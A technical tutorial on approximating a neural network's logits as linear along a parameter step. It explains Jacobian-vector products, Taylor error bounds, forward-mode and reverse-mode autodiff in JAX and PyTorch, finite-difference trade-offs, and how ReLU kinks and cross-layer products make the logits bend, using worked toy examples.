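# Linearising network logits along a parameter step: the Jacobian-vector product approximation and where it breaks down

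## Logits, parameters and a short step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters. When the network has to choose among K options, it turns an input into K raw scores, called logits. An image classifier has one logit per class. A language model takes the text so far as input and has one logit per token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers both cases with a single definition, since the mathematics doesn't depend on what the options are.

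Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The ratio of two probabilities is then exp(z_i − z_j), so a lead of 1 makes option i about 2.7 times as probable as option j, whatever the other logits are. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct option y:

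ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training lowers this loss, averaged over many examples, by moving the parameters a little at a time.

### Slopes and the straight line

Collect all the parameters into one long vector θ. Pick a direction v, a vector of length 1 with an entry for every parameter, and move a distance τ along it, to θ + τv. The direction can be the downhill gradient of the loss, the update from an optimiser such as Adam rescaled to length 1, or a random vector. For one fixed input, each logit is now a function of the single number τ, and it has a slope at the starting point:

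a_k = dz_k/dτ at τ = 0, which equals v · ∇z_k

Here ∇z_k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the parameters. Stacking the K gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J of the logits, and Jv contains the slopes of all K logits along v. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a billion parameters, J would have 10¹⁴ entries, which makes it impractical to form. A Jacobian-vector product computes Jv without forming J.

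The linearised logits follow the slopes in a straight line:

z_k(τ) ≈ z_k(0) + a_k τ

The remainder is the true logit minus this approximation.

Rules for choosing a step size use the linear approximation. For example, *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) derives a cap on τ from the slopes of the logits. Second-order optimisers use the approximation to get a workable curvature matrix for the loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix. People also use it to predict how an update will change a model. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) traces a version of the linearity assumption through methods for editing or erasing single facts in a language model.

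A toy model with two parameters, u and w, is enough to show the line and its failure. Let its two logits be z_1 = uw and z_2 = w, start at u = 1 and w = 2, and take v = (0.6, 0.8). Both logits start at 2, so each option has probability one half. Along the step,

z_1(τ) = (1 + 0.6τ)(2 + 0.8τ) = 2 + 2τ + 0.48τ²

z_2(τ) = 2 + 0.8τ

The slopes are 2 and 0.8. The second logit is exactly linear, but the first has a remainder of 0.48τ² because it multiplies two parameters that both change. Such products occur whenever one layer of a network feeds another. In the table, option 1 is correct.

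| τ | True z_1 | Linearised z_1 | True loss | Loss from linearised logits | Straight-line loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.205 | 2.2 | 0.633 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| 0.5 | 3.12 | 3 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 4 | 0.171 | 0.263 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 7.92 | 6 | 0.013 | 0.087 | −0.507 |

### How large the remainder can be

For any logit that is twice differentiable along the step, Taylor's formula gives the remainder as an integral:

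z_k(τ) − z_k(0) − a_k τ = ∫₀^τ (τ − s) z_k″(s) ds

If the second derivative is at most C in absolute value between 0 and τ, the remainder is at most Cτ²/2. In the toy model, C is 0.96 for the first logit, and the remainder equals the bound because the second derivative is constant.

The bound requires C to limit the second derivative along the whole step, because a small second derivative at the starting point doesn't guarantee a small one halfway along. The error relative to the predicted change is at most Cτ/(2|a_k|). Halving the step therefore quarters the bound on the absolute error but only halves the bound on the relative error. For a logit whose slope is near zero, the relative error can be very large at any practical step.

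The second derivative here is vᵀH_k v, where H_k is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the logit with respect to the parameters. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) emphasise in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the Hessian of the model's output controls departure from linearity, and that it differs from the Hessian of the loss. The loss can have a large Hessian even when the logits are perfectly linear in the parameters.

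For all the logits together, the analogous condition limits how fast the Jacobian changes. Suppose the Jacobian changes by at most Ls over a distance s along the step, in the norm that measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) proves that the error vector then has length at most Lτ²/2. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the bound Lτ². Both bounds are correct, but the second is looser because it omits the factor of one half that comes from integrating Ls along the step.

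### Linear in what?

Papers use the phrase "first-order approximation" to describe approximations of different things. Some expand the loss. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), for example, writes the loss on a training sample as a linear function of the distance between a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. Others expand the logits, but in the input, with the parameters fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) expands them in the image, prompt and earlier output tokens to estimate how much each contributes to the next-token logits.

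Results about the input do not carry over to the parameters. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) points out that when a network's only non-linearities are ReLUs (which pass positive numbers and zero out negative ones) and max-pooling, the first-order expansion in the input is exact within some small neighbourhood. The network is still curved in its parameters there. For example, multiplying the first toy logit by an input x gives uwx, which is exactly linear in x but still has a τ² term when u and w move together.

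Linearising the logits is easily confused with linearising the loss, because both expansions use the same parameter step. *Automatic Gradient Descent* (Bernstein, Mingard et al., 2023) separates them with an identity that requires only differentiability. The error of the linearised loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the error of the linearised logits, weighted by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The second is the error from treating the loss as linear in the logits. For cross-entropy, this second term equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones.

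At τ = 1 in the toy model, the first term is −0.5 × 0.48 = −0.24 and the second is about +0.318. They mostly cancel, so the straight-line loss is off by only 0.078. The loss computed from the linearised logits is off by 0.092, even though that calculation is more faithful. An accurate loss forecast is therefore weak evidence that the logits moved in a straight line. By τ = 2 the cancellation no longer keeps the forecast accurate, and the straight-line loss is negative, which is impossible for a cross-entropy.

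### Linear logits still give a curved loss

*Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) uses the combination in the table's fifth column, a network linearised in its weights with the true loss left on top, under the name "Taylor loss". Even if the remainder were zero, this loss would bend. Substituting the linearised logits gives

ℓ(τ) = −z_y(0) − a_y τ + log Σ_j exp(z_j(0) + a_j τ)

The first derivative of the loss is the mean of the a_k under the current probabilities, minus a_y. The second derivative is the variance of the a_k under the same probabilities. For temperature scaling, where a single factor multiplies all the logits, Mattei and Loureiro prove that the first two derivatives of the log-sum term are the mean and variance of the logits. The algebra is the same because scaling also moves the logits along a straight line.

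The softmax gives every option a positive probability, so the variance of the slopes is zero only if all the slopes are equal. If any of them differ, the variance is positive and the loss curves upwards.

The probabilities are also nonlinear in τ. The rate of change of p_k is p_k times the amount by which a_k exceeds the average slope, and both p_k and that average change as τ grows. With linearised logits, the toy model's first probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2τ)), an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears 1.

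### Only differences between slopes count

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities don't change. *AutoTool* (2025) includes a short proof of the converse, that two sets of logits give identical probabilities only if they differ by a common constant.

A single slope therefore means little by itself. In the toy model, slopes of 2 and 0.8 have the same effect on the prediction as slopes of 1.2 and 0. A more useful summary is the slope spread Δ_a. For a single input, this is the largest slope minus the smallest, and for a batch it is the largest such difference across the inputs. The spread also limits the curvature of the loss under linear logits, because numbers in an interval of width Δ_a have a variance of at most Δ_a²/4. The toy model starts exactly at that limit, with a spread of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36.

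Steps with large slopes and no spread are easy to construct in real language models. The output layer usually multiplies a vector of internal activity by a matrix with one row per token, so subtracting the same vector from every row shifts all the logits by the same amount. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to find equivalent output layers that lose less accuracy when stored with fewer bits per weight. Before any compression, the shifted linear layers matched the originals to a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁹. Google's Gemma 4 needed a correction because it applies a tanh function to its logits before the softmax. The tanh compresses large values more than small ones, so an equal shift in every logit becomes unequal across tokens. For such a model, z_k must be the logit after the tanh.

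If the linearisation error is the same for every logit, the predicted probabilities are exactly right, because adding a constant to all the logits does not change the softmax. A fair comparison of true and linearised logits should therefore first subtract from each set its own mean over the K options. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) applies this projection when comparing a language model's consecutive logits. Centring is also convenient for people who can only query a model through a commercial interface, which typically returns log-probabilities rather than logits. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so centring either one gives the same numbers, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes.

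### One step and a whole run

Everything so far concerns one step from one starting point. Take a single step of plain gradient descent on an example x with learning rate η. The parameters move by −η J(x)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. To first order, the logits on some other input x′ then change by

−η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g

The matrix J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is the tangent kernel for the two inputs, and its entries are inner products between gradients at x′ and gradients at x. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses Ren and Sutherland's log-probability version of this formula, which has an error of order η², to study how training on one prompt changes the response to another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the formula from single predictions to the multi-token responses used in fine-tuning.

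Such inner products can predict unwanted effects. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients for factual statements with those for their negations in current language models and found them strongly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85 in their main test. To first order, then, a typical step that makes a model more likely to produce a factual statement also makes it more likely to produce the negation.

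A training run consists of many such steps, and the kernel can change between them, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes in its one-step derivation. Suppose a run takes N steps of length τ in the same direction, with the same bound C throughout. Linearising once, at the starting point, gives an error of up to C(Nτ)²/2. Recomputing the slopes at every step gives an error of up to Cτ²/2 per step, so the bound on the total is NCτ²/2, which is N times smaller.

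Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) measured the error of this linear approximation in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, using a three-layer network, 200 units wide, trained with a squared loss to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Adding up a new linear approximation at every update tracked the trained network orders of magnitude better than a single expansion at initialisation, and the accumulated error was negligible at small learning rates. Adam-type optimisers make larger updates, so they needed a smaller learning rate than stochastic gradient descent for the approximation to be equally accurate. The method needs the actual parameters at every step, so it can analyse a completed run but cannot forecast the end of training from the beginning.

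Shrinking the learning rate can make each step arbitrarily short, but it does not make the total distance the parameters travel short. For a model with a single output, Liu and colleagues show that fitting an example requires moving the parameters by at least the initial error divided by the largest gradient norm. Whether one expansion can cover that distance depends on how fast the Jacobian changes along the way. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive a sufficient condition for a solution to exist near the linear one. Let d be the length of the shortest step that would fit all the training data if the model were exactly linear, and let σ be the smallest singular value of the training-set Jacobian at the start, assuming it has full row rank. The condition is that the rate L at which the Jacobian changes is at most σ/(4d).

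## Computing every logit's slope with one Jacobian-vector product

The logit slopes are the entries of Jv. J is too large to form, but forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the product without it. It runs the network once and computes, alongside each value, the rate at which that value changes as the parameters move along v. The rates computed for the logits are the slopes.

A dot over a symbol denotes its rate of change with respect to τ. As the parameters move along θ + τv, each changes at a rate equal to its entry in v, while the network's input is fixed and has rate zero. Each operation then computes the value and rate of its output from the values and rates of its inputs, using the ordinary rules of calculus. In the two-parameter toy model, the first logit was uw, with u = 1, w = 2, u̇ = 0.6 and ẇ = 0.8. The product rule gives its rate as u̇w + uẇ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which matches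 the slope found earlier but does not require multiplying out the polynomial.

The slopes are exact apart from rounding. Only the straight line drawn from them is an approximation.

Software documentation calls the value the "primal" and its rate of change the "tangent". PyTorch's *Forward-mode Automatic Differentiation (Beta)* calls the pair a dual tensor, after the dual numbers of algebra.

### The rule for each kind of layer

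A linear layer multiplies its input y by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Its output x = Wy + b has the rate

ẋ = Wẏ + Ẇy + ḃ

There are two matrix terms because both the weights and the inputs from earlier layers change. In the first layer ẏ is zero, so only Ẇy and the bias term remain. If v changes only the output layer, ẏ is also zero there, and the logits are exactly linear in τ.

An activation function σ acts on each number separately, so the chain rule gives ẏ = σ′(x)ẋ. For a ReLU, σ′(x) is 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. A unit with negative input therefore has an output rate of zero, however fast its input is changing. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so their rates add too.

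Layer normalisation takes more work, because every output depends on every input. The layer subtracts the mean μ of its inputs, divides by s (the square root of their variance plus a small constant), then multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift β. Write x̂ for (x − μ)/s. The output γx̂ + β has the rate

γ̇x̂ + β̇ + (γ/s) [ẋ − mean(ẋ) − x̂ mean(x̂ẋ)]

with both means taken over the entries of the layer's input. The bracket removes the parts of ẋ that normalisation would undo. If all the inputs rise at the same rate, mean(ẋ) cancels the movement completely. If they spread out from their mean in proportion, the last term cancels it, except for a trace left by the small constant. Many language models use a variant called RMS normalisation, which never subtracts a mean, and its rule is the same without μ, mean(ẋ) and usually β.

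Attention is the operation through which a transformer moves information between tokens. Token i has a query vector q_i, and each token j that it can attend to has a key k_j and a value vector c_j. With queries of length m, the scores are s_ij = q_i · k_j/√m. A softmax over j turns the scores into weights p_ij, and the output o_i is the weighted sum of the c_j. The rates follow in the same order:

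ṡ_ij = (q̇_i · k_j + q_i · k̇_j)/√m

ṗ_ij = p_ij (ṡ_ij − Σ_l p_il ṡ_il)

ȯ_i = Σ_j (p_ij ċ_j + ṗ_ij c_j)

The middle line is the rule already given for the output probabilities, with scores in place of logits. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives these equations in matrix form for a direction in parameter space. In that form, the weighted average is a separate correction to the output that accounts for the change in the softmax's denominator.

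### A three-class network

An example network has one input, two hidden ReLU units and three classes. The input is 1, the first-layer weights are u = (1, 0.2), and the output matrix V has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The parameters move along a direction d, with first-layer part du = (0.5, −1) and output part dV, which has rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Stage | Value | Rate along d |
|---|---|---|
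| Input | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden units before the ReLU | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, −1) |
| Hidden units after the ReLU | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, −1) |
| Logits | (2, 0.2, 0.8) | (1, 0, 1.7) |

Both hidden units are positive, so the ReLU passes their rates through unchanged. The change in the hidden units contributes V(0.5, −1) = (1, −1, 1.5) to the logit slopes, and the change in the output weights contributes dV(1, 0.2) = (0, 1, 0.2). Adding these gives the slopes (1, 0, 1.7), so the slope spread is 1.7.

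The second logit has a slope of zero because two large contributions cancel. The change in the first layer contributes −1, and the change in the output layer contributes +1. The logit can still change over a finite step, as the exact path of this network will show.

Here the step is τd, so τ = 1 moves the parameters by the length of d, which is √(0.25 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √3.25 ≈ 1.80. Along the unit vector d/1.80, the slopes would be about (0.55, 0, 0.94). Either convention predicts the same logits, as long as the slopes and the step length use the same one.

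### Pearlmutter's R-operator

For neural networks, the usual reference for these rules is Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*. The purpose was different: to multiply the Hessian of the loss by a vector without storing the Hessian. Pearlmutter defined an operator

R{f(w)} = d/dr f(w + rv) at r = 0

which is the dot used above under another name. Applied to the weights it returns v, and it obeys the sum, product and chain rules. Pearlmutter then applied it mechanically to each equation of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. The equations for the forward pass turn into the two-term weight rule and the activation rule. Stopping at the logits gives the Jacobian-vector product. Carrying on through the backward equations gives the Hessian times v, for about as much computation as another gradient.

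Pearlmutter acknowledged that Werbos had published the same algorithm in 1988 and that Møller found it independently in 1993. Werbos derived it by backpropagating through backpropagation, which produces the equations in the opposite order.

### The calls in JAX and PyTorch

Nobody needs to write the layer rules by hand for a standard network. In JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, the function jax.jvp takes a function, a point and a direction, and returns the function's value together with its rate. This is the three-class network:

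```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

def logits(p):
    return p["V"] @ jax.nn.relu(p["u"] * 1.0)

p = {"u": jnp.array([1.0, 0.2]),
     "V": jnp.array([[2.0, 0.0], [0.0, 1.0], [1.0, -1.0]])}
d = {"u": jnp.array([0.5, -1.0]),
     "V": jnp.array([[0.0, 0.0], [1.0, 0.0], [0.0, 1.0]])}

z, a = jax.jvp(logits, (p,), (d,))
# z is (2, 0.2, 0.8) and a is (1, 0, 1.7), up to rounding
```

The function being differentiated must take the parameters as its argument. In PyTorch a model normally keeps its parameters inside itself, so there is an extra step. PyTorch's *torch.func API Reference* (2025) provides functional_call for this, which runs a model with whatever parameters the caller supplies:

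```python
from torch.func import functional_call, jvp

params = {n: p.detach() for n, p in model.named_parameters()}

def logits(params):
    return functional_call(model, params, (x,))

z, a = jvp(logits, (params,), (direction,))
```

Here x is a batch of inputs, and direction is a dictionary with the same names and shapes as params. The reference page for PyTorch's *torch.func.jvp* specifies tensor arguments, but dictionaries also work, and PyTorch's *Neural Tangent Kernels* tutorial uses them to pass its parameters. Both calls return one slope per class for every input in the batch, because v is the same for every input.

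Older tutorials may use functorch.jvp, which PyTorch has deprecated in favour of torch.func.jvp, or torch.autograd.functional.jvp, which gives the same answer by a slower route described below. PyTorch's lower-level interface treats any tensor without an attached rate as constant. This is convenient for freezing a layer, but it also freezes any parameter left out by mistake, without raising an error.

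JAX can compute slopes along many directions from the same point at once. In a JAX example with 128 directions and a very small model, looping over the directions took 80.2 ms and the vectorised version took 1.32 ms. Much of that gap is the overhead of launching many tiny operations, so a large network would gain less. Alternatively, jax.linearize does the computation at θ once and returns a function that maps any direction to its slopes. This avoids repeating that computation for each direction, but uses memory that grows with the size of the network. PyTorch's equivalent is torch.func.linearize.

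### Getting the same slopes by reverse mode

Training uses reverse mode, which starts from an output and works back to the parameters. One backward pass from logit k gives the gradient ∇z_k, which is row k of J. The dot product of this gradient with v is the slope a_k. For the third logit of the worked network, the gradient is (1, −1) for the first-layer weights and (1, 0.2) for the third row of V. Its dot product with d is 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.7, as before.

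This calculation covers only one class and one input, so finding all the slopes for a single next-token prediction with a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 100,000 backward passes. Each pass also needs the stored activations (the intermediate values of the forward pass), whereas forward mode can discard a layer's values once the next layers have used them. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) still builds its Jacobian from backward passes because it needs the complete matrix. With far more parameters than outputs, building that matrix by rows takes fewer passes than building it by columns.

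Reverse mode is also more efficient for finding the slope of one logit, or of the difference between two logits, along many directions. A single backward pass gives a gradient, and we can take its dot product with any number of candidate steps.

Townsend's blog post *A new trick* (2017) describes how to compute all K slopes with two reverse passes. The first pass computes Jᵀw for any vector w with one entry per logit. The second differentiates the dot product vᵀJᵀw with respect to w, which gives Jv. Because the dot product is linear in w, this gradient doesn't depend on w's value, so w can be a vector of zeros.

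PyTorch's `torch.autograd.functional.jvp` uses this double-backward method, but its documentation recommends `torch.func.jvp` for speed. Double backward is still a useful fallback when PyTorch's forward mode doesn't support an operation and raises the error "forward-mode AD not implemented for operator X". It works if the operation's backward rule is itself differentiable.

### Finite differences

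The cheapest method to program is to move the parameters a small distance ε and see how the logits change:

a_k ≈ [z_k(ε) − z_k(0)]/ε

Ignoring curvature causes a truncation error of at most Cε/2, the earlier remainder bound divided by ε. For the worked network, the exact slopes are (1, 0, 1.7). Using ε = 0.1 gives (1, 0.05, 1.6), and ε = 0.01 gives (1, 0.005, 1.69).

Shrinking ε further eventually increases the error. If rounding puts each computed logit off by up to δ, their difference can be off by 2δ, and dividing by ε turns that into 2δ/ε. The bound on the total error, Cε/2 + 2δ/ε, is smallest at ε = 2√(δ/C), where it equals 2√(δC). With C = 1 and a logit slightly above 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, δ is at least 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the best ε and the error bound there are both about 0.0005. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, δ is about 0.004 and the smallest bound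 is about 0.125, which is too large for many purposes. A deep network accumulates rounding errors over its layers, so its δ will usually be larger than these figures in either format.

A central difference uses a point on each side:

a_k ≈ [z_k(ε) − z_k(−ε)]/(2ε)

In the central difference, the second-derivative terms cancel, which leaves a truncation error proportional to ε². This allows a larger ε, which reduces rounding error. On the worked network, the central difference is exact, apart from rounding, for any ε below 0.2. At ε = 0.5 it gives (1, 0.3, 1.55), because the second hidden unit switches off between the starting point and one of the two evaluations.

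Pearlmutter pointed out that precision is also lost before the network runs, because adding a tiny change to a much larger weight rounds part of the change away. The problem is severe when v is a unit vector in a large model. With a billion parameters, a typical entry of v is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so ε = 10⁻⁴ changes a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the stored change can be wrong by nearly a third. In bfloat16 the weight would not change. Whether an ε from another paper is suitable therefore depends on the length of the direction and the number format.

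Forward mode has rounding error too, but it never subtracts two nearly equal logits or divides by a small ε. Finite differences are still a good independent check on it. In JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook*, a finite difference gives 1.3041 for one directional derivative of a small model's loss, and automatic differentiation gives 1.3007. The model is smooth and JAX uses 32-bit numbers by default, so rounding in the finite difference probably explains most of the gap. PyTorch's gradcheck makes a similar comparison, but it tests only reverse mode unless check_forward_ad=True is set.

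### What the slopes cost

Matrix multiplications take up most of the running time in most large networks, so counting them gives a rough comparison of the methods. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) counts one multiplication per linear layer for a forward pass, and three for a forward and backward pass together. Forward mode also needs three: Wy for the value, then Wẏ and Ẇy for the rate. JAX's documentation likewise says that a JVP takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function. The other entries below are counted the same way, for the slopes of one input.

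| Method | Multiplications per linear layer | Keeps all activations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | 3 | No | Rounding |
| Reverse mode, K classes | 1 + 2K | Yes | Rounding |
| Double backward | 5 | Yes | Rounding |
| One-sided difference | 2 | No | Proportional to ε, plus magnified rounding |
| Central difference | 2 | No | Proportional to ε², plus magnified rounding |

In training, it is hard to merge the JVP with the step's own forward pass, because the optimiser's direction isn't available until the backward pass has finished. The network therefore has to run again. Reusing stored values, as jax.linearize does, would avoid recomputing Wy but would take memory. A one-sided difference needs only one multiplication if the training step has already computed the unperturbed logits.

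Sao timed both approaches on ResNet-18 with batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images on an RTX 6000 Ada GPU. A plain training step took 12.6 ms. Estimating the slope spread by finite differences raised the total to 20.9 ms, and using an exact JVP raised it to 28.7 ms.

Sao also describes a JVP as taking about as long as 1.5 forward passes, which is hard to reconcile with those timings. If a forward pass is about a third of a training step, it takes roughly 4 ms here. The exact JVP added 16.1 ms, or nearly four forward passes, and finite differences added 8.3 ms, or about two. It is safer to plan for four forward passes per exact JVP, at least for this kind of network in unoptimised code. The added time matters less if the slopes are only for monitoring. Sao's longer ResNet-18 runs logged the finite-difference estimate every 50 steps, which at these timings would add little more than 1% to the training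 time.

The ResNet figures are not a guide to language models, where attention raises a separate difficulty. Standard attention code builds a table of scores for every pair of tokens. At 32,768 tokens that is about a billion scores per attention head, and forward mode also needs each score's rate of change. FlashAttention, the usual remedy, works through the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. But *Channel Match* (2026) explains that the stock version returns the output without its rate of change. Ordinary PyTorch attention under `torch.func.jvp` builds the full table.

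Lu and Song (2024), in *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models*, showed how to compute attention and its JVP in one pass. The loop over blocks keeps two additional running sums for each query, which the attention rule needs. One is the average score rate Σ_j p_ij ṡ_ij, and the other is the same sum with each term multiplied by its value vector. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) reports that an attention JVP usually takes about three times as much computation as the standard forward pass, and provides faster code for it. Both papers generate images and differentiate along changes in the input and in time, but an attention kernel works the same way wherever its incoming rates come from. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* uses a kernel for parameter directions.

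Without such a kernel, one can use plain attention or approximate the JVP with finite differences. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) uses PyTorch's "math" attention, which supports forward mode and was sufficient for its image models. When training on several GPUs, it applies the JVP inside PyTorch's parallel wrapper, because the wrapper's synchronisation code is incompatible with forward mode. *FishBack* (2026) uses central differences with ε = 10⁻⁴ for a model with 8 billion parameters, because forward mode conflicted with its fused attention and normalisation kernels. It perturbs 4,096 internal activations, which avoids the problem of spreading a tiny step over billions of weights.

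Forward-mode differentiation along parameter directions works on small language models. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) used it on Pythia-70M, a public model with 70 million parameters, and used finite differences for its smaller regression and next-token tasks. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) used JVPs to train on linearised versions of transformers with up to 150 million parameters. They describe the computational overhead as substantial and present the method as a tool for analysis.

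### Dropout, batch normalisation and kinks

A JVP gives the slopes of the function the code runs, which may not be the function the user intended.

Dropout switches off a new random set of units on every forward pass during training. A JVP computed with dropout on is correct only for the units that survived that pass. Finite differences can be far off, because their two evaluations may use different sets of units. Suppose the second hidden unit of the worked network is present in one evaluation and missing from the other. The third logit then jumps from 0.8 to 1 even if the parameters don't change, and with ε = 0.001 the estimated slope is about 200 instead of 1.7. Turning dropout off fixes this, as does reusing the same random mask in every evaluation, including the one that later tests the linear prediction.

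Batch normalisation standardises each feature with the current batch's statistics in training mode and with stored running averages in evaluation mode, so the logits are a different function of the parameters in each mode. In training mode, the slopes for one image depend on the other images in the batch, and the rate rule has the same correction terms as layer normalisation, with means taken over the batch. In evaluation mode, μ and s are constants, so the bracket in that rule reduces to ẋ. For example, if a direction only raises a bias just before the normalisation layer, every slope is zero in training mode because the batch mean rises by the same amount. In evaluation mode, the layer's output changes by γ/s per unit increase in the bias.

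Training mode is the right choice for studying how an update changes the loss on its own batch, and evaluation mode is the right choice for studying the deployed model. Each extra forward pass in training mode also updates the running averages in the batch normalisation layers. PyTorch's `replace_all_batch_norm_modules_` prevents this by deleting the averages, but the layers then use batch statistics even in evaluation mode, so it is unsuitable for computing the deployed model's slopes.

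A ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero. If the second first-layer weight of the worked network is 0 instead of 0.2, with the same direction d, the second hidden unit stays off for positive τ and the slopes are (1, 1, 0.5). For negative τ it switches on, and the slopes are (1, 0, 1.5). JAX and PyTorch both set the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, which gives the correct slopes for positive τ here but would give the wrong ones if that entry of du had the opposite sign. A central difference averages the two sides and returns (1, 0.5, 1), which is wrong for both signs of τ.

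Exact zeros are uncommon in a trained network, though zero-initialised layers and blank inputs can produce them. Inputs close to zero are much more common, and the slopes are then correct only until the unit switches. The forward-mode pass provides the values needed to estimate when that will happen. A unit with input x and rate ẋ reaches its kink after a step of about |x|/|ẋ|, if it is moving towards zero. For the second hidden unit in the unmodified three-class network, this ratio is 0.2/1 = 0.2. Sao uses the 1st percentile of this ratio across the feed-forward units of a small transformer as a warning signal. The ratio ignores the sign of the rate, so it also counts units moving away from their kinks.

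## Why logits bend: the exact error in a deep network

The linear approximation is exact when a step changes only the output layer, which follows from the rule for linear layers. In the three-class network, holding the first layer fixed gives the logits (2, 0.2 + τ, 0.8 + 0.2τ) for a step of any length.

When the step also changes earlier layers, the logits usually bend, because weights in different layers multiply each other, ReLU units switch on and off, and smooth operations such as attention have their own curvature.

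### Weights in different layers multiply

Suppose that a linear layer's weights W and its input y both change along the step, at constant rates Ẇ and ẏ. The layer's output is then

(W + τẆ)(y + τẏ) = Wy + τ(Ẇy + Wẏ) + τ²Ẇẏ

A Jacobian-vector product gives the middle term. The last term is the error, which is zero unless both the weights and the input change. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu et al., 2024) expresses this in terms of second derivatives. For a linear layer, the only ones that can be nonzero are the mixed derivatives, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input.

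Stacking layers makes the products longer. Littwin, Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures*, write the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, times a switch that equals 1 if every ReLU on the path is on and 0 otherwise. The step changes each weight in the moving layers by τ times its entry in v. As long as no switch changes, a path through m moving layers contributes a polynomial in τ of degree at most m. Each logit is a sum of these polynomials, so its degree in τ is at most the number of moving layers. The coefficient of τ is the logit slope, and the higher-order terms make up the remainder. This polynomial form holds only for networks without normalisation or attention.

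The count changes if a network reuses its weights. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) studies transformers that run the same blocks several times. If a network applies a moving matrix R times, that matrix can appear R times on a single path, so it can add R to the degree.

With two layers, the polynomial stops at τ². *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) considers a network that applies a matrix A, then ReLUs, then a matrix B. If the on-off pattern stays fixed, the second derivative of the output along a joint step (ΔA, ΔB) is

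2 ΔB D ΔA x

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Neither layer contributes any curvature by itself.

For the three-class network, both hidden units start active, so D is the identity. The first layer's change moves them by (0.5, −1), and multiplying this by the output layer's change gives (0, 0.5, −1). As before, the parameters move by τd. The logits are

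(2 + τ, 0.2 + 0.5τ², 0.8 + 1.7τ − τ²)

The second logit rises despite its slope of zero, because the product of the two layers' changes does not cancel.

### ReLU units switch

The polynomial is valid until a ReLU unit switches. If a unit's pre-activation h (the number that enters the ReLU) is moving towards zero, the ratio |h|/|h′| again estimates when the unit switches, where h′ is the rate of change of h with respect to τ. This ratio, the kink distance, is exact in the first layer, where h is linear in τ. In deeper layers h can be nonlinear in τ, so the ratio is only a first-order estimate.

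In the three-class network, the first hidden unit is growing, so it never switches for positive τ. The second reaches its kink at τ = 0.2. Beyond that point it outputs zero, and the logits follow a different polynomial:

(2 + τ, τ + 0.5τ², 1 + 0.5τ)

The two formulas agree at τ = 0.2, so no logit jumps there, but the slope of the second logit jumps from 0.2 to 1.2 and the slope of the third drops from 1.3 to 0.5.

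| τ | True logits | Linearised logits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.1, 0.205, 0.96) | (2.1, 0.2, 0.97) | (0, 0.005, −0.01) |
| 0.2 | (2.2, 0.22, 1.1) | (2.2, 0.2, 1.14) | (0, 0.02, −0.04) |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.625, 1.25) | (2.5, 0.2, 1.65) | (0, 0.425, −0.4) |
| 1 | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | (3, 0.2, 2.5) | (0, 1.3, −1) |

At τ = 0.5, products between the layers contribute 0.125 to the second logit's remainder, and the switch contributes the other 0.3. For the third logit, the products contribute −0.25 and the switch contributes −0.15.

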